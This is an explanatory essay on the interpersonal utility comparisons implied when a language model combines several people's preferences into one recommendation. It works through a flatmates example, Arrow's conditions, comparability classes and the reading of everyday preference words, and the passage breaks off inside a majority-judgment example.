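# The interpersonal utility comparisons a language model assumes when it aggregates preferences

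## From several people's statements to one decision

An interpersonal utility comparison compares one person's well-being, or the size of one person's gain or loss, with another's. People often make such comparisons, as when a family gives the front seat to the child who gets carsick. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the comparisons mean anything. Social choice theory is the study of how a group can get from many people's preferences or interests to one decision. Theorists in the field have worked out in some detail what a decision rule can do with and without these comparisons.

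Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now help to make decisions of this kind. An *LLM aggregator* is a language model that takes several people's statements about a set of options and returns one recommendation or ranking for the group. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) offered a shared chat for tasks such as finding a restaurant to fit everyone's tastes. OpenAI later set July 9, 2026 as the start of the feature's wind-down (*Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*). Others have appeared since. Laguilles (2026), in *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats*, describes a service that friends can add to a text conversation, where it weighs their different tastes and suggests places for the group. Google's Tabletop, which is open only to US adults on a waiting list, includes polls and votes (Sood, 2026, *Google's new Tabletop experiment*).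 Friends who decide by poll can see how their votes produced the decision, but they can't see how a concierge that only names a restaurant reached its choice.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem formally: each user has a separate utility function, an action may help one user and harm another, and a single model that serves them all is in effect aggregating utility. Training data usually has one user giving instructions, and training on human feedback typically reduces preferences to a single score. Neither supplies a rule for conflicts between users, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may side with whoever writes most assertively. Their experiments test whether models obey priorities fixed in advance, such as rank within a company, so they don't settle that point. The paper leaves the open-ended weighing of preferences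 to later work.

### The flatmates

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal share a flat and ask a language model to choose what happens there on Friday night: a party (x), a dinner for a few friends (y) or a quiet night (z). Ana says a party would be great, a dinner nearly as good, and a quiet night fine. Ben says he would quite like a party, would like a dinner slightly less, and thinks a quiet night is fine. Cal says he finds parties unbearable and could put up with a dinner, but a quiet night is fine.

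Here is one way to read their words as numbers from 0 to 10, with each option's total and lowest number underneath.

| | x (party) | y (dinner) | z (quiet night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Cal | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 14 | 12 |
| Lowest | 0 | 3 | 4 |

*Majority voting* compares the options two at a time and ranks one above the other if more people prefer it. Ana and Ben both put x, the party, first, so it beats each of the others by two votes to one. The *utilitarian sum* picks the option with the highest total utility, which is y, the dinner. *Maximin* picks the option that gives its worst-off person the highest utility. Cal would be at 0 with a party and at 3 with a dinner, while nobody falls below 4 on a quiet night, so maximin picks z, the quiet night. In research on group recommendation, the sum is called Additive Utilitarian and maximin is called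 Least Misery.

So the same table has three different winners, depending on the rule, and there is a case for each. Two of the three flatmates want the party most. Moving from the party to the dinner lowers Ana's and Ben's scores by one point each and raises Cal's by three. The quiet night is easiest on Cal. Nothing in the table shows which of these reasons should win, so anyone who recommends an option has taken a side, perhaps without noticing.

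*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gave three language models the ratings of five options by pairs of users, and picked out 1,200 cases in which the sum and maximin had different winners. In one case, the two users rated option C at 1 and 9 and option D at 4 and 4, so C had the higher total and D the higher minimum. When allowed to combine the ratings in any reasonable way, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

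The models seldom raised the choice of rule unprompted. When the users asked for a joint recommendation and left open who should decide how to combine their ratings, the models committed to one option in 93 to 98 percent of the conflict cases. They were able to apply the rules, since they found the right winner every time when Du told them which rule to use on a subset of the same cases. When the users kept the trade-off for themselves, the models almost always explained how different methods would lead to different options and asked which method to use. Du had only two users, though, and they supplied numbers on a shared scale. The flatmates' statements are in words, which adds a step.

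### Reading the words and combining the utilities

A *utility* is a number that stands for how good an option is for a person, or how much that person wants it, with higher numbers for better options. If utilities are *ordinal*, only their order matters. Ana's 7, 6 and 4 for the party, the dinner and the quiet night could then be replaced by 100, 2 and 1, which keep the same order. If utilities are *cardinal*, the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's numbers matter too. Ana's gap between the dinner and the quiet night is twice her gap between the party and the dinner, and 100, 2 and 1 don't preserve that ratio. Similarly, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the readings, but a rise that was twice as large as another stays twice as large.

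A *utility profile* is a table giving each person's utility for each option, like the one above without its last two rows. A *social welfare functional* is a rule that assigns a group ranking of the options to every utility profile. For the flatmates' profile, the utilitarian sum ranks y first, then x, then z. Maximin ranks z first, then y, then x, which is the reverse of the majority ranking.

An LLM aggregator that starts from ordinary words must therefore decide how to read the words as utilities and how to combine those utilities. Either decision can change the recommendation. Suppose the model takes Cal's "unbearable" to be worth 2 instead of 0, perhaps to allow for exaggeration. The party's total rises to 15, and it now beats the dinner under the utilitarian sum, even though the words and the rule are the same as before.

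Different pairs of readings and rules can also lead to the same recommendation. A model that suggests the dinner may be adding up the numbers in the table. Or it may be applying maximin to a different reading, in which Ana and Ben were only being polite about the quiet night, so that their "fine" is worth 3, while Cal really would be content with it, at 5, and could manage the dinner at 4. The lowest utilities are then 0 for the party, 4 for the dinner and 3 for the quiet night, so maximin picks the dinner too.

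Any such reading goes beyond what the flatmates wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that adjectives such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible" have a fixed order but do not in general carry information about how far apart they are, so the gaps in the table are an addition. Using 4 for all three people's "fine" is another addition, because it treats the word as marking the same level of well-being whoever uses it. Whether this second addition matters depends on the rule. Majority voting uses only the order within each row, so its result doesn't depend on Cal's 4 being equal to Ana's. Maximin compares numbers from different rows, and the sum weighs Cal's gain against Ana's and Ben's losses. Social choice theorists classify rules by which of these comparisons they need.

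### Arrow's conditions

Much of this theory goes back to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. Arrow (1951) proved that, with three or more options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can satisfy five modest-looking conditions. Sen (1970) replaced the rankings with utility profiles, which made it possible to state exactly what a rule assumes about comparisons between people and to ask which assumptions avoid Arrow's result.

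Arrow deliberately used only rankings because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). Sen's framework allows such comparisons but doesn't justify them. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, note the common complaint that work in this tradition assumes comparability without making clear when that assumption is justified.

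The conditions apply to rankings and, with small changes, to utility profiles.

*Universal domain* requires the rule to give an answer whatever the people want. The flatmates' tastes are unusually orderly because they line up along a scale from loud to quiet. Ana and Ben always prefer the louder of two options, and Cal always prefers the quieter. A rule that worked only for groups whose tastes line up like this would fail the condition.

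The result must also be *a complete and transitive ranking*. A complete ranking compares every pair of options, with ties allowed. In a transitive ranking, if the group puts x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then it puts x at least as high as z. For some combinations of preferences, majority voting violates transitivity. Suppose Ana still prefers x, then y, then z, but Ben prefers y, then z, then x, and Cal prefers z, then x, then y. Now two of the three prefer the party to the dinner, two prefer the dinner to the quiet night, and two prefer the quiet night to the party. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. An assistant that chose the evening's plan by successive majority votes would end up with a different option depending on which pair it compared first.

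*Weak Pareto* requires the group to rank one option above another whenever every person strictly prefers it. Suppose the flat has a rule that always ranks a quiet night first. The rule violates weak Pareto on any Friday when Ana, Ben and Cal all prefer a party.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the group ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities for those two. The Borda count, a voting method, violates it. With three options, each person gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. In the original profile the party gets 7 points, the dinner 6 and the quiet night 5. Then Cal hears that the neighbours are having a party, and moves the quiet night from first place to second, below the dinner but still above the flat's own party. Nobody has changed their mind about the party or the dinner, but the dinner now gets three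 points from Cal instead of two and ties with the party at 7. The effect can be larger with four options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a candidate who leads another by 11 points to 10 falls behind by 9 to 10, although each voter still ranks the two in the same order.

This condition covers available options as well as unavailable ones, though the word "irrelevant" suggests only the latter. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the political theorist Gerry Mackie, the condition requires that the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot.

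Finally, *non-dictatorship* rules out a person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want. If Ana holds the lease and the rule makes Ana's ranking the flat's ranking, Ana is a dictator. Getting their way on a given night doesn't make someone a dictator. In the original profile, the majority ranking is the same as Ana's and Ben's, but either of them would lose to the other two in other profiles.

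### What it means for a model to assume a comparison

If a model recommends the dinner, that is not evidence that it internally weighed Cal's distress against the fun Ana and Ben would have. Here, a model "implicitly assumes" that gains and losses are comparable between people if its outputs, over many different sets of statements, form the pattern that a rule relying on such comparisons would produce. This definition describes only the model's outputs and leaves open how the model arrived at them.

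Social choice theory already treats rules this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an aggregation rule as a mapping from individual inputs to collective outputs, and different instructions can give the same mapping. One person might add up the three flatmates' utilities while another takes their average. They would always rank the options identically, so they follow the same rule in the sense that matters here. Du likewise cautions that when a model's choice matches a rule's winner, this does "not imply that the model internally represented or followed" the rule.

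The attribution also doesn't establish whether the comparison is true. A model may act as if Cal's three points outweighed the two that Ana and Ben lose, but Cal may habitually exaggerate how bad things are. Caradonna and Raines make a similar distinction in their theory. They ask when a planner can justify treating differences in utility as amounts on a common scale, and make no claim about what individuals literally feel.

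A single answer doesn't show which rule a model follows. The dinner, as above, fits the sum under one reading and maximin under another. Varying the statements helps narrow down the rule. If Cal had called the party slightly worse than the dinner, instead of unbearable, everyone's order of preference would have stayed the same, and majority voting would have given no reason to change the recommendation. A model that regularly switched from the dinner to the party after such edits would be responding to more than the order.

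Models also don't always give the same answer twice. When Du repeated an identical request, the selected option changed in 8 percent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 percent for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. An assumption inferred from such outputs is a tendency of one model prompted in one way, and it may well differ in the next version.

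## Which comparisons between people a rule relies on

Social choice theorists find out which comparisons a rule relies on by changing the numbers in a utility profile and checking whether the group ranking changes. If dividing all of Cal's utilities by ten changes the winner, the rule was using the size of Cal's numbers relative to Ana's and Ben's. If rescaling one person's utilities never affects the ranking, the rule doesn't use that information.

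Whoever aggregates the preferences supplies the utility numbers. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) treats each utility function as one person's interests as judged by the planner who has to decide. Likewise, the utilities a language model infers from the flatmates' words are the model's own estimates of their interests.

### Levels, gains and zeros

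Write uᵢ(x) for person i's utility under option x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of statement about such utilities.

A *level comparison* is a claim that one person is at least as well off under one option as another person is under the same or another option:

uᵢ(x) ≥ uⱼ(y)

In the flatmates' table, Ben is better off with a dinner, at 5, than Cal is, at 3.

A *unit comparison* is a claim about how large one person's gain or loss is relative to another's. It fixes the ratio between the two at some number λ:

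(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) / (uⱼ(w) − uⱼ(z)) = λ

If the flat switches from a party to a dinner, Cal gains 3 and Ana loses 1. The ratio of Cal's change to Ana's is −3, so Cal's gain is three times Ana's loss.

A *zero comparison* is a claim that a person's utility is above, at or below zero. It is useful only if zero stands for something, such as an evening the person finds just acceptable. The 0 in the flatmates' table has no such meaning yet, so Cal's 0 for the party only shows that his utility for it is lower than his utility for his other options and lower than anyone else's for any option.

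Level and unit comparisons can also concern a single person. Cal prefers a quiet night to a dinner (a level comparison), and moving from the party to the dinner raises his utility three times as much as moving from the dinner to the quiet night (a unit comparison). Arrow accepted statements about one person's order of preference as meaningful, including the first comparison, but not the second.

### Changes that lose no information

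A *comparability class* is an assumption about which utility comparisons are meaningful. Theorists define each class by the changes it permits to the utility numbers. A statement is meaningful if no permitted change alters whether it is true. If a permitted change turns one profile of utilities into another, the two profiles contain the same information, so a rule that respects the class must rank the options identically in both.

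In the table below, φ is an increasing function, so a larger input always gives a larger output. The letters a and b stand for numbers, and a is positive. A subscript i means that the function or number can differ from person to person.

| Class | Permitted change to uᵢ | Comparisons between people that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal noncomparability | φᵢ(uᵢ) | none |
| Cardinal noncomparability | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | none |
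| Ordinal level comparability | φ(uᵢ) | levels |
| Cardinal unit comparability | auᵢ + bᵢ | gains and losses |
| Cardinal full comparability | auᵢ + b | levels, gains and losses |
| Ratio-scale full comparability | auᵢ | levels, gains and losses, position relative to zero |
| Ordinal measurement with a shared zero | φᵢ(uᵢ), with φᵢ(0) = 0 | position relative to zero |

The first two classes, ordinal and cardinal noncomparability, differ only in what they preserve within each person. For example, only cardinal noncomparability preserves the fact that Cal's first step is three times his second.

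The algebra shows why the subscripts matter. Under cardinal unit comparability, a unit comparison becomes

(auᵢ(x) + bᵢ − auᵢ(y) − bᵢ) / (auⱼ(w) + bⱼ − auⱼ(z) − bⱼ)

Subtracting one of a person's utilities from another cancels that person's b, and dividing one person's difference by another's cancels the shared a, so the ratio stays the same. If each person had their own a, the ratio would be multiplied by aᵢ/aⱼ, which could be any positive number. A separate b for each person can, however, change which person has the higher utility. For example, adding 6 to Cal's utilities raises his utility with a dinner from 3 to 9, above Ben's 5.

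A class that allows fewer comparisons restricts a rule more. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains this by sorting all possible profiles into groups of profiles that carry the same information. A rule must rank the options the same way for every profile in a group. A class that discards more information has larger groups, so the rule must give the same ranking for more profiles.

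Suppose there are three people and three options, and all nine utilities are different. Under ordinal noncomparability, only each person's own ranking of the options matters. Each person has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Under ordinal level comparability, the order of all nine utilities matters, and there are 362,880 possible orders. So for each combination of separate rankings, a rule that can compare levels may distinguish 1,680 cases that a rule limited to those rankings must treat alike. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) gives the general formulas for both counts.

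The classes can't all be ranked from less information to more. Ordinal level comparability permits the same uneven stretching of everyone's scale, which preserves who is better off than whom but can change the relative sizes of gains. Cardinal unit comparability preserves the relative sizes of gains but permits moving one person's whole scale up or down, which can change who is better off.

### Three changes to the flatmates' profile

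Three changes to the original table separate the rules from the first section.

The first change divides Cal's utilities by 10, giving 0, 0.3 and 0.4. Their order and the ratios between the gaps stay the same, but his gains and losses are now small next to Ana's and Ben's. The second change adds 6 to each of Cal's original utilities, giving 6, 9 and 10. His gains and losses stay the same size, but he is now much better off relative to the others. The third change squares everyone's original utilities. Because none of the numbers is negative, squaring preserves the order of all nine, but it widens the gaps near the top of the scale more than those near the bottom.

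| Change | Totals for x, y, z | Sum picks | Lowest for x, y, z | Maximin picks | Majority picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13, 14, 12 | y | 0, 3, 4 | z | x |
| Cal's utilities divided by 10 | 13, 11.3, 8.4 | x | 0, 0.3, 0.4 | z | x |
| 6 added to Cal's utilities | 19, 20, 18 | y | 6, 5, 4 | x | x |
| Everyone's utilities squared | 85, 70, 48 | x | 0, 9, 16 | z | x |

Majority voting picks the party every time because none of the three changes affects how any person ranks the options. The rule is compatible with ordinal noncomparability, the class that permits the most changes to utilities.

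The sum switches from the dinner to the party when Cal's utilities shrink, because Cal's gain from the dinner is then only 0.3, less than the 2 points that Ana and Ben lose between them. Squaring the utilities also switches the sum to the party, because Ana then loses 13 and Ben 11, while Cal gains only 9. Adding 6 to Cal's utilities makes no difference, because it adds 6 to the total of every option. The sum therefore relies on the relative sizes of people's gains and losses but not on who is better off than whom, which fits cardinal unit comparability.

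Adding 6 points to Cal's utility for every option changes maximin's choice but not the sum's. Ben then has the lowest or joint-lowest utility under every option, so maximin selects the party, which he likes best. Squaring everyone's original utilities leaves maximin's choice at the quiet night. So would applying any other increasing function to everyone, because the lowest number for each option stays the lowest and the order among those lowest numbers stays the same. Maximin therefore fits ordinal level comparability. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) note in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that leximin, which breaks maximin's ties by looking at the next worst-off person, does too.

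Maximin's choice can change when one person's utilities are rescaled separately, even though it stayed the same when Cal's were divided by 10. If Cal's utilities are multiplied by 10 instead, they become 0, 30 and 40, the lowest values are 0, 5 and 4, and maximin picks the dinner. A changed winner proves that a rule depends on something the change disturbed, but one example in which the winner stays the same doesn't prove that the rule is unaffected by that kind of change.

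Some rules need both kinds of comparison. d'Aspremont and Gevers's 2002 survey includes a family of rules that weight people by how well off they are under each option. Suppose the worst-off person's utility counts three times, the next person's twice and the best-off person's once. The original profile then gives 19 for the party, 25 for the dinner and 24 for the quiet night, so the dinner wins. Adding 6 to Cal's utilities makes the party win by 37 to 36, because the weights fall on different people. Squaring everyone's original utilities instead makes the party win by 121 to 113, because the gaps have changed. Since either change can alter the winner, this rule needs cardinal full comparability.

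All these rules give the same result when everyone's utilities are rescaled in the same way, such as from a scale of 0 to 10 to one of 0 to 100. Under full comparability, the choice of scale doesn't matter, as long as it is the same for everyone.

### Adding up without a common scale

The *normalised sum* adds utilities, yet it passes the two tests that involve only Cal's scale. It first rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst available option to 1 for their best, and then adds them. If minᵢ and maxᵢ are person i's lowest and highest utilities, the rescaled utility of x is

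(uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no range to rescale, and can get 0 for everything without affecting the result.

Arrow credited the rescaling to a suggestion by the philosopher Abraham Kaplan. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gave the full rule its name and derived it from a set of axioms. For the flatmates, the rule produces these numbers.

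| | x (party) | y (dinner) | z (quiet night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cal | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1.92 | 1 |

The party narrowly beats the dinner. Multiplying Cal's utilities by any positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by that number, and a constant added to all of them cancels in each subtraction. Neither change affects Cal's row, so the normalised sum respects cardinal noncomparability.

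The rule does not respect ordinal noncomparability, because it uses the relative sizes of the gaps within each row. Replacing all the original utilities with their square roots keeps each person's ranking the same but raises the dinner's total to 2.09, while the party's remains 2.

### Whether equal ranges are a comparison

So the normalised sum needs no information about how one person's scale relates to another's, but it may still compare people. In the original table, Ana's utilities span 3 points, Ben's 2 and Cal's 4. The normalised sum ranks options exactly as a weighted sum that counts each of Ana's points as 1/3, each of Ben's as 1/2 and each of Cal's as 1/4. This gives the most weight per point to Ben, who seems to care least about the choice.

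The numbers within each row can be measured without comparing one person with another. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, measure them with gambles, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Cal's 0.75 for the dinner would mean that he finds it exactly as good as a gamble with a 75 percent chance of a quiet night and a 25 percent chance of a party. An interviewer could learn this from Cal alone, then ask Ana and Ben similar questions. Adding the answers together does compare people, because it lets a rise of 0.1 for Cal cancel a fall of 0.1 for Ana.

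Karni and Weymark assume that differences on the rescaled measure are the right way to compare gains and losses between people, and they call this assumption normative. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, whether or not they do. They add an axiom of impartiality, which says that if two people have opposite preferences between two gambles, equally strong on this measure, and everyone else is indifferent, then the group should be indifferent too. They derive the normalised sum from these assumptions, some assumptions about choice under risk, and strong Pareto, which lets a single person's preference decide when nobody else objects.

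Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, infer comparisons between people from a planner's choices. Suppose a planner can shift a little probability from Ben's worst option to his best without affecting anyone else. They ask how much probability would have to move from Ana's best option to her worst for the planner to regard the two shifts as cancelling out. The ratio of the two shifts is an exchange rate between Ben and Ana, which the planner's choices can reveal even if the planner never mentions a comparison. Under the normalised sum, the rate is always one to one. Planners who favoured a minority with unusual tastes, or discounted preferences they disapproved of, would have different rates.

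Critics of the rescaling object that the gap between best and worst options may matter more to one person than to another. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) recall an example from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over one dollar. Each person's best and worst outcomes differ by a dollar, but it would be odd to conclude that the dollar matters equally to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about treating a modest eater with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar as equally well off. In the flat example, Ben's options run from "fine" to something he would "quite like", while Cal's run from "unbearable" to "fine", so giving them equal ranges seems to misrepresent how much is at stake for each.

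According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, defenders of the equality such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal treat everyone's best option as equivalent, and everyone's worst likewise, as a matter of fairness rather than fact. On that view, each flatmate gets the same range of influence, regardless of how strong their feelings or words are. This justification avoids the charge of factual error, but it doesn't explain why these two points in particular should be equated. Fleurbaey and Zuber prefer to align people's utilities at a poverty line. Any such pair of fixed points would also remove the effects of rescaling each person's utilities separately, so we can't choose between them using the invariance condition alone.

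It is hard to call equal ranges a comparison between people without saying the same of majority voting. Suppose the dinner is cancelled, leaving two options. Every flatmate has one at 1 and the other at 0, so the party gets 2 and the quiet night gets 1, the same totals as in a vote. Counting Ben's full range as equal to Cal's is then the same as counting their votes equally. The Borda count also treats each step down a person's ranking as the same size for everyone, and Karni and Weymark describe their measure as a continuous version of that idea.

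The comparability classes sort rules by the information they need, not by the trade-offs they make. The normalised sum needs no comparisons between people as input, so it belongs under cardinal noncomparability, but it still trades one person's gains against another's at a rate the rule itself sets. The philosopher Isaac Levi, and later Nebel (2023) in *Ethics without numbers*, warned against inferring from a rule's invariance that its user holds the matching view about comparability. Someone could think that people's well-being is perfectly comparable and still choose a rule that ignores the comparisons, perhaps because they consider them morally irrelevant. If an LLM aggregator's recommendations matched the normalised sum, the model would be acting as if everyone had equally much at stake, and it would therefore be misleading to say that it regards people as incomparable.

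The rate also depends on which options are available, since a new best or worst option changes the range. The normalised sum therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dhillon and Mertens accept this violation, arguing that if comparisons must come from people's preferences, evidence that one person cares more than another must come partly from how each ranks other options.

### A shared zero

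A rule can also use a single fixed point that has the same meaning for everyone. *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route* (List 2001) studies the case in which utilities are ordinal except that zero is fixed. Each person's scale can be stretched or squeezed separately, but no utility can change sign.

This is enough for a *head-count rule*, which ranks one option above another if it leaves fewer people below zero and breaks ties using the ranking of one person chosen in advance. If zero means "acceptable", the party puts one person below zero, because Cal finds parties unbearable. He could put up with a dinner, and the other two would accept anything, so neither the dinner nor the quiet night puts anyone below zero. The dinner wins if Ana breaks the tie, and the quiet night wins if Cal does.

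The tie-breaker looks arbitrary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the rule is less compelling than maximin or the sum. Majority voting would be a more natural way to break ties, but it can produce cycles whenever everyone finds all the options acceptable. The rule also ignores how far below zero someone's utility falls, so an evening that Cal finds slightly unpleasant counts the same as one that would make him leave the flat.

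A shared zero still involves a comparison between people. If Cal is below it and Ana is above it, Cal is worse off than Ana, and no permitted change can reverse that. Treating their zeros as the same level would be a mistake if Ana called an evening acceptable only when she enjoyed it, while Cal called one acceptable whenever he could get through it.

A shared zero also has to be fixed. In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers considered a class that permits a separate rescaling for each person and a common shift for all, so everyone's zero moves together. They proved that sharing a zero in this way adds nothing to cardinal noncomparability. For example, the class permits halving Cal's utilities, adding 6 to everyone's, doubling Cal's and then subtracting 6 from everyone's. These steps return Ana's and Ben's utilities to their original values but leave Cal's 6 higher than before, so any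 level comparison with him is lost.

### Extra weight for the worse off

A *prioritarian sum* gives more weight to a gain if the person who receives it is badly off. One version raises each utility to a power r between 0 and 1 before adding:

u₁(x)ʳ + u₂(x)ʳ + … + uₙ(x)ʳ

With r = 1/2, the rule adds square roots, so a rise from 0 to 1 adds one point to the total, while a rise from 9 to 10 adds about 0.16. The flatmates' totals are 5.10 for the party, 6.42 for the dinner and 6.00 for the quiet night. The dinner comes first, as under the ordinary sum, but the quiet night now ranks above the party.

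This rule needs more than cardinal full comparability. Adding 12 to all nine utilities in the original table changes neither their order nor the gaps between them, but it reverses the rule's ranking of the party and the quiet night, which now score 12.07 and 12. If the dinner fell through, the recommendation would depend on where zero was.

Roberts explains why full comparability cannot support this kind of concern. Adding the same amount to everyone's utility counts as no change, so there is no way to tell whether a whole society lives in abject poverty or unlimited wealth. Full comparability also prevents a rule from becoming more averse to inequality as inequality grows. In one of his examples, a rule treats the utilities (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good for two people. Rescaling then forces it to treat (10, 10) and (6, 18) as equally good too, even though the gap between the two people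 is twice as large in (6, 18) as in (8, 14).

Ratio-scale full comparability fixes the zero and permits only a common rescaling. The square-root rule ranks outcomes the same way after such a rescaling, because multiplying every utility by 4, for example, doubles every total. But the rule as written works only if no utility is negative. Blackorby and Bossert describe a family of rules that extends it below zero by turning a utility of −t into −β × tʳ, where β is a positive number. With r = 1/2 and β = 1, a rise from −1 to 0 adds 1 to the total, whereas a rise from −16 to −15 adds only about 0.13, so the worse-off person gets less weight below zero. Making r larger than 1 fixes this for negative utilities but creates the same problem for positive ones. Nebel therefore counts the exclusion of some reasonable-looking prioritarian views among the drawbacks of ratio scales.

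Another family that Blackorby and Bossert discuss, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, gives priority to the worse off on both sides of zero. It scores an option by

−(e^(−γu₁(x)) + … + e^(−γuₙ(x)))

where γ is a positive number that sets how strong the priority is. As γ approaches zero the rule's ranking approaches that of the sum, and as γ grows it approaches maximin. Adding the same number to everyone's utility makes no difference to the ranking, so this rule can do without a fixed zero. What it needs is a fixed unit. With γ = 1, the quiet night wins in the original table, with a score of −0.055 against −0.059 for the dinner. Divide every utility by 10, as if the scale had run from 0 to 1 all along, and the dinner wins by −1.90 to −2.01.

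Whether the recommendation should change depends on why the numbers changed. If someone has only rewritten the flatmates' scores on a scale of 0 to 1, the flatmates haven't changed and the quiet night should still win. If all three now care a tenth as much about the evening, Cal's dislike of parties is less serious, and the dinner may be the better choice. Nebel, building on an observation by Sen, points out that a utility profile can't distinguish these two cases because it contains only numbers, not what they measure.

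## What everyday words say about strength of preference

An LLM that aggregates preferences starts with sentences instead of numbers, so it has to determine which comparisons between people those sentences support. "I'd rather have a dinner than a party" ranks two options, while "I can't stand parties" suggests a level of distress, which a listener might compare with someone else's.

### Five kinds of statement

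Domshlak and Joachims (2012), in *Unstructuring User Preferences*, sort preference statements so that software can use them, for example to help someone search a database of used cars. *Comparative* statements say that one option is "better" or "worse" than another. *Classificatory* statements rate a single option, for example as "good" or "very bad". Some statements compare two preferences, as when someone prefers x to y more than z to w. When a decision affects several people, it helps to add two more kinds of statement, those about what the speaker could not accept and those about the speaker's needs or circumstances.

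| Kind | Example | Class supported at face value | Premise needed to compare people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | "I prefer a dinner to a party" | ordinal noncomparability | none would help, since the statement gives only an order |
| Grade | "A party would be awful" | ordinal level comparability | the same grade marks the same level for everyone |
| Intensity | "I slightly prefer the party" | cardinal unit comparability | the same word marks the same size of gain for everyone |
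| Threshold | "I couldn't live with a party" | ordinal measurement with a shared zero | everyone's limit is at the same level |
| Need or circumstance | "A party would cost me my job" | depends on the premise | certain situations are equally good or bad for everyone |

*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) works out which comparisons follow from different kinds of evidence, including people's choices, facial expressions and descriptions of their own pleasure or pain. The last two columns apply its results.

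Suppose first that a grade such as "awful" has to mark the same level of utility for everyone. If we squared all of Cal's utilities, "awful" would mark the square of its old level for Cal. To keep its meaning the same for all three flatmates, we would have to square Ana's and Ben's utilities too. The premise therefore permits only changes that everyone shares, which is the definition of ordinal level comparability.

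Intensity words such as "slightly" describe differences in utility. Adding 6 to all of Cal's utilities doesn't change the size of the gain that "slightly" refers to for him. Doubling them doubles that gain, so everyone else's utilities would have to double too to keep comparisons between people the same. These words therefore give cardinal unit comparability, provided we also know how each person would choose between gambles, because those choices determine the relative sizes of that person's own utility differences.

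Without such a premise, we can't use people's words to compare the strength of their preferences. We could multiply Cal's utilities by ten, leave Ana's and Ben's alone, and suppose that Cal needs ten times as strong a feeling before he uses any given word. Everything the three of them said would still be consistent with the new utilities. For this reason, List calls these premises non-empirical.

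A statement such as "a party would cost me my job" doesn't mention a preference. We can use it to compare people's preferences if we stipulate that some situations are equally good or bad for everyone. Suppose the flatmates agree to count a sleepless night before an early shift as 0 for each of them and a perfect evening as 10. Each flatmate's answers to questions about gambles, of the kind Karni and Weymark use, would then place the other options on this scale. The resulting numbers would allow both level and unit comparisons. If the flatmates agree only that going from the sleepless night to the perfect evening is an equal gain for everyone, they can compare gains but not levels.

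List calls these stipulations normative. A flatmate with a heart condition could reasonably object that a sleepless night is worse for some people than for others. List's framework can allow for this by using a different situation for each person, but someone still has to decide which situations count as equivalent.

The flatmates mix several kinds of statement. Ana calls a party "great", which is a grade. Ben would like a dinner "slightly less", which is an intensity. Cal "could put up with" a dinner, which is a threshold, and his "unbearable" could be either a very low grade or a limit he won't cross. Nobody states how much Cal would gain if the flat switched from a party to a dinner. A model that adds utilities has to infer that gain from the distance between "unbearable" and "could put up with", but grades don't determine how far apart two options are. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist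 Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) gives an example from health surveys. Researchers often convert the answers "excellent", "very good", "good", "fair" and "poor" into 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would be equally valid.

### A common language of grades

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki (2007) argue in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* that people can share the meanings of grades. They start from juries that already do, in figure skating, wine tasting and piano competitions. These judges usually give grades rather than rankings. The grades come from what Balinski and Laraki call a *common language*, an ordered set of grades that everyone on the jury understands.

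In *Election by Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki (2011) say that rules and regulations define grades, and that people learn what the grades mean by using them, as they do with school marks and hotel stars. A grade is also absolute, meaning that it depends only on the candidate who receives it, so it stays the same when other candidates enter or withdraw. Balinski and Laraki conclude that grades in a common language permit comparisons between people.

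Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, gives an example of what rankings miss. Voters grade two candidates as follows.

| Share of voters | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 30% | Excellent | Inadequate |
| 36% | Acceptable | Excellent |
| 24% | Inadequate | Acceptable |

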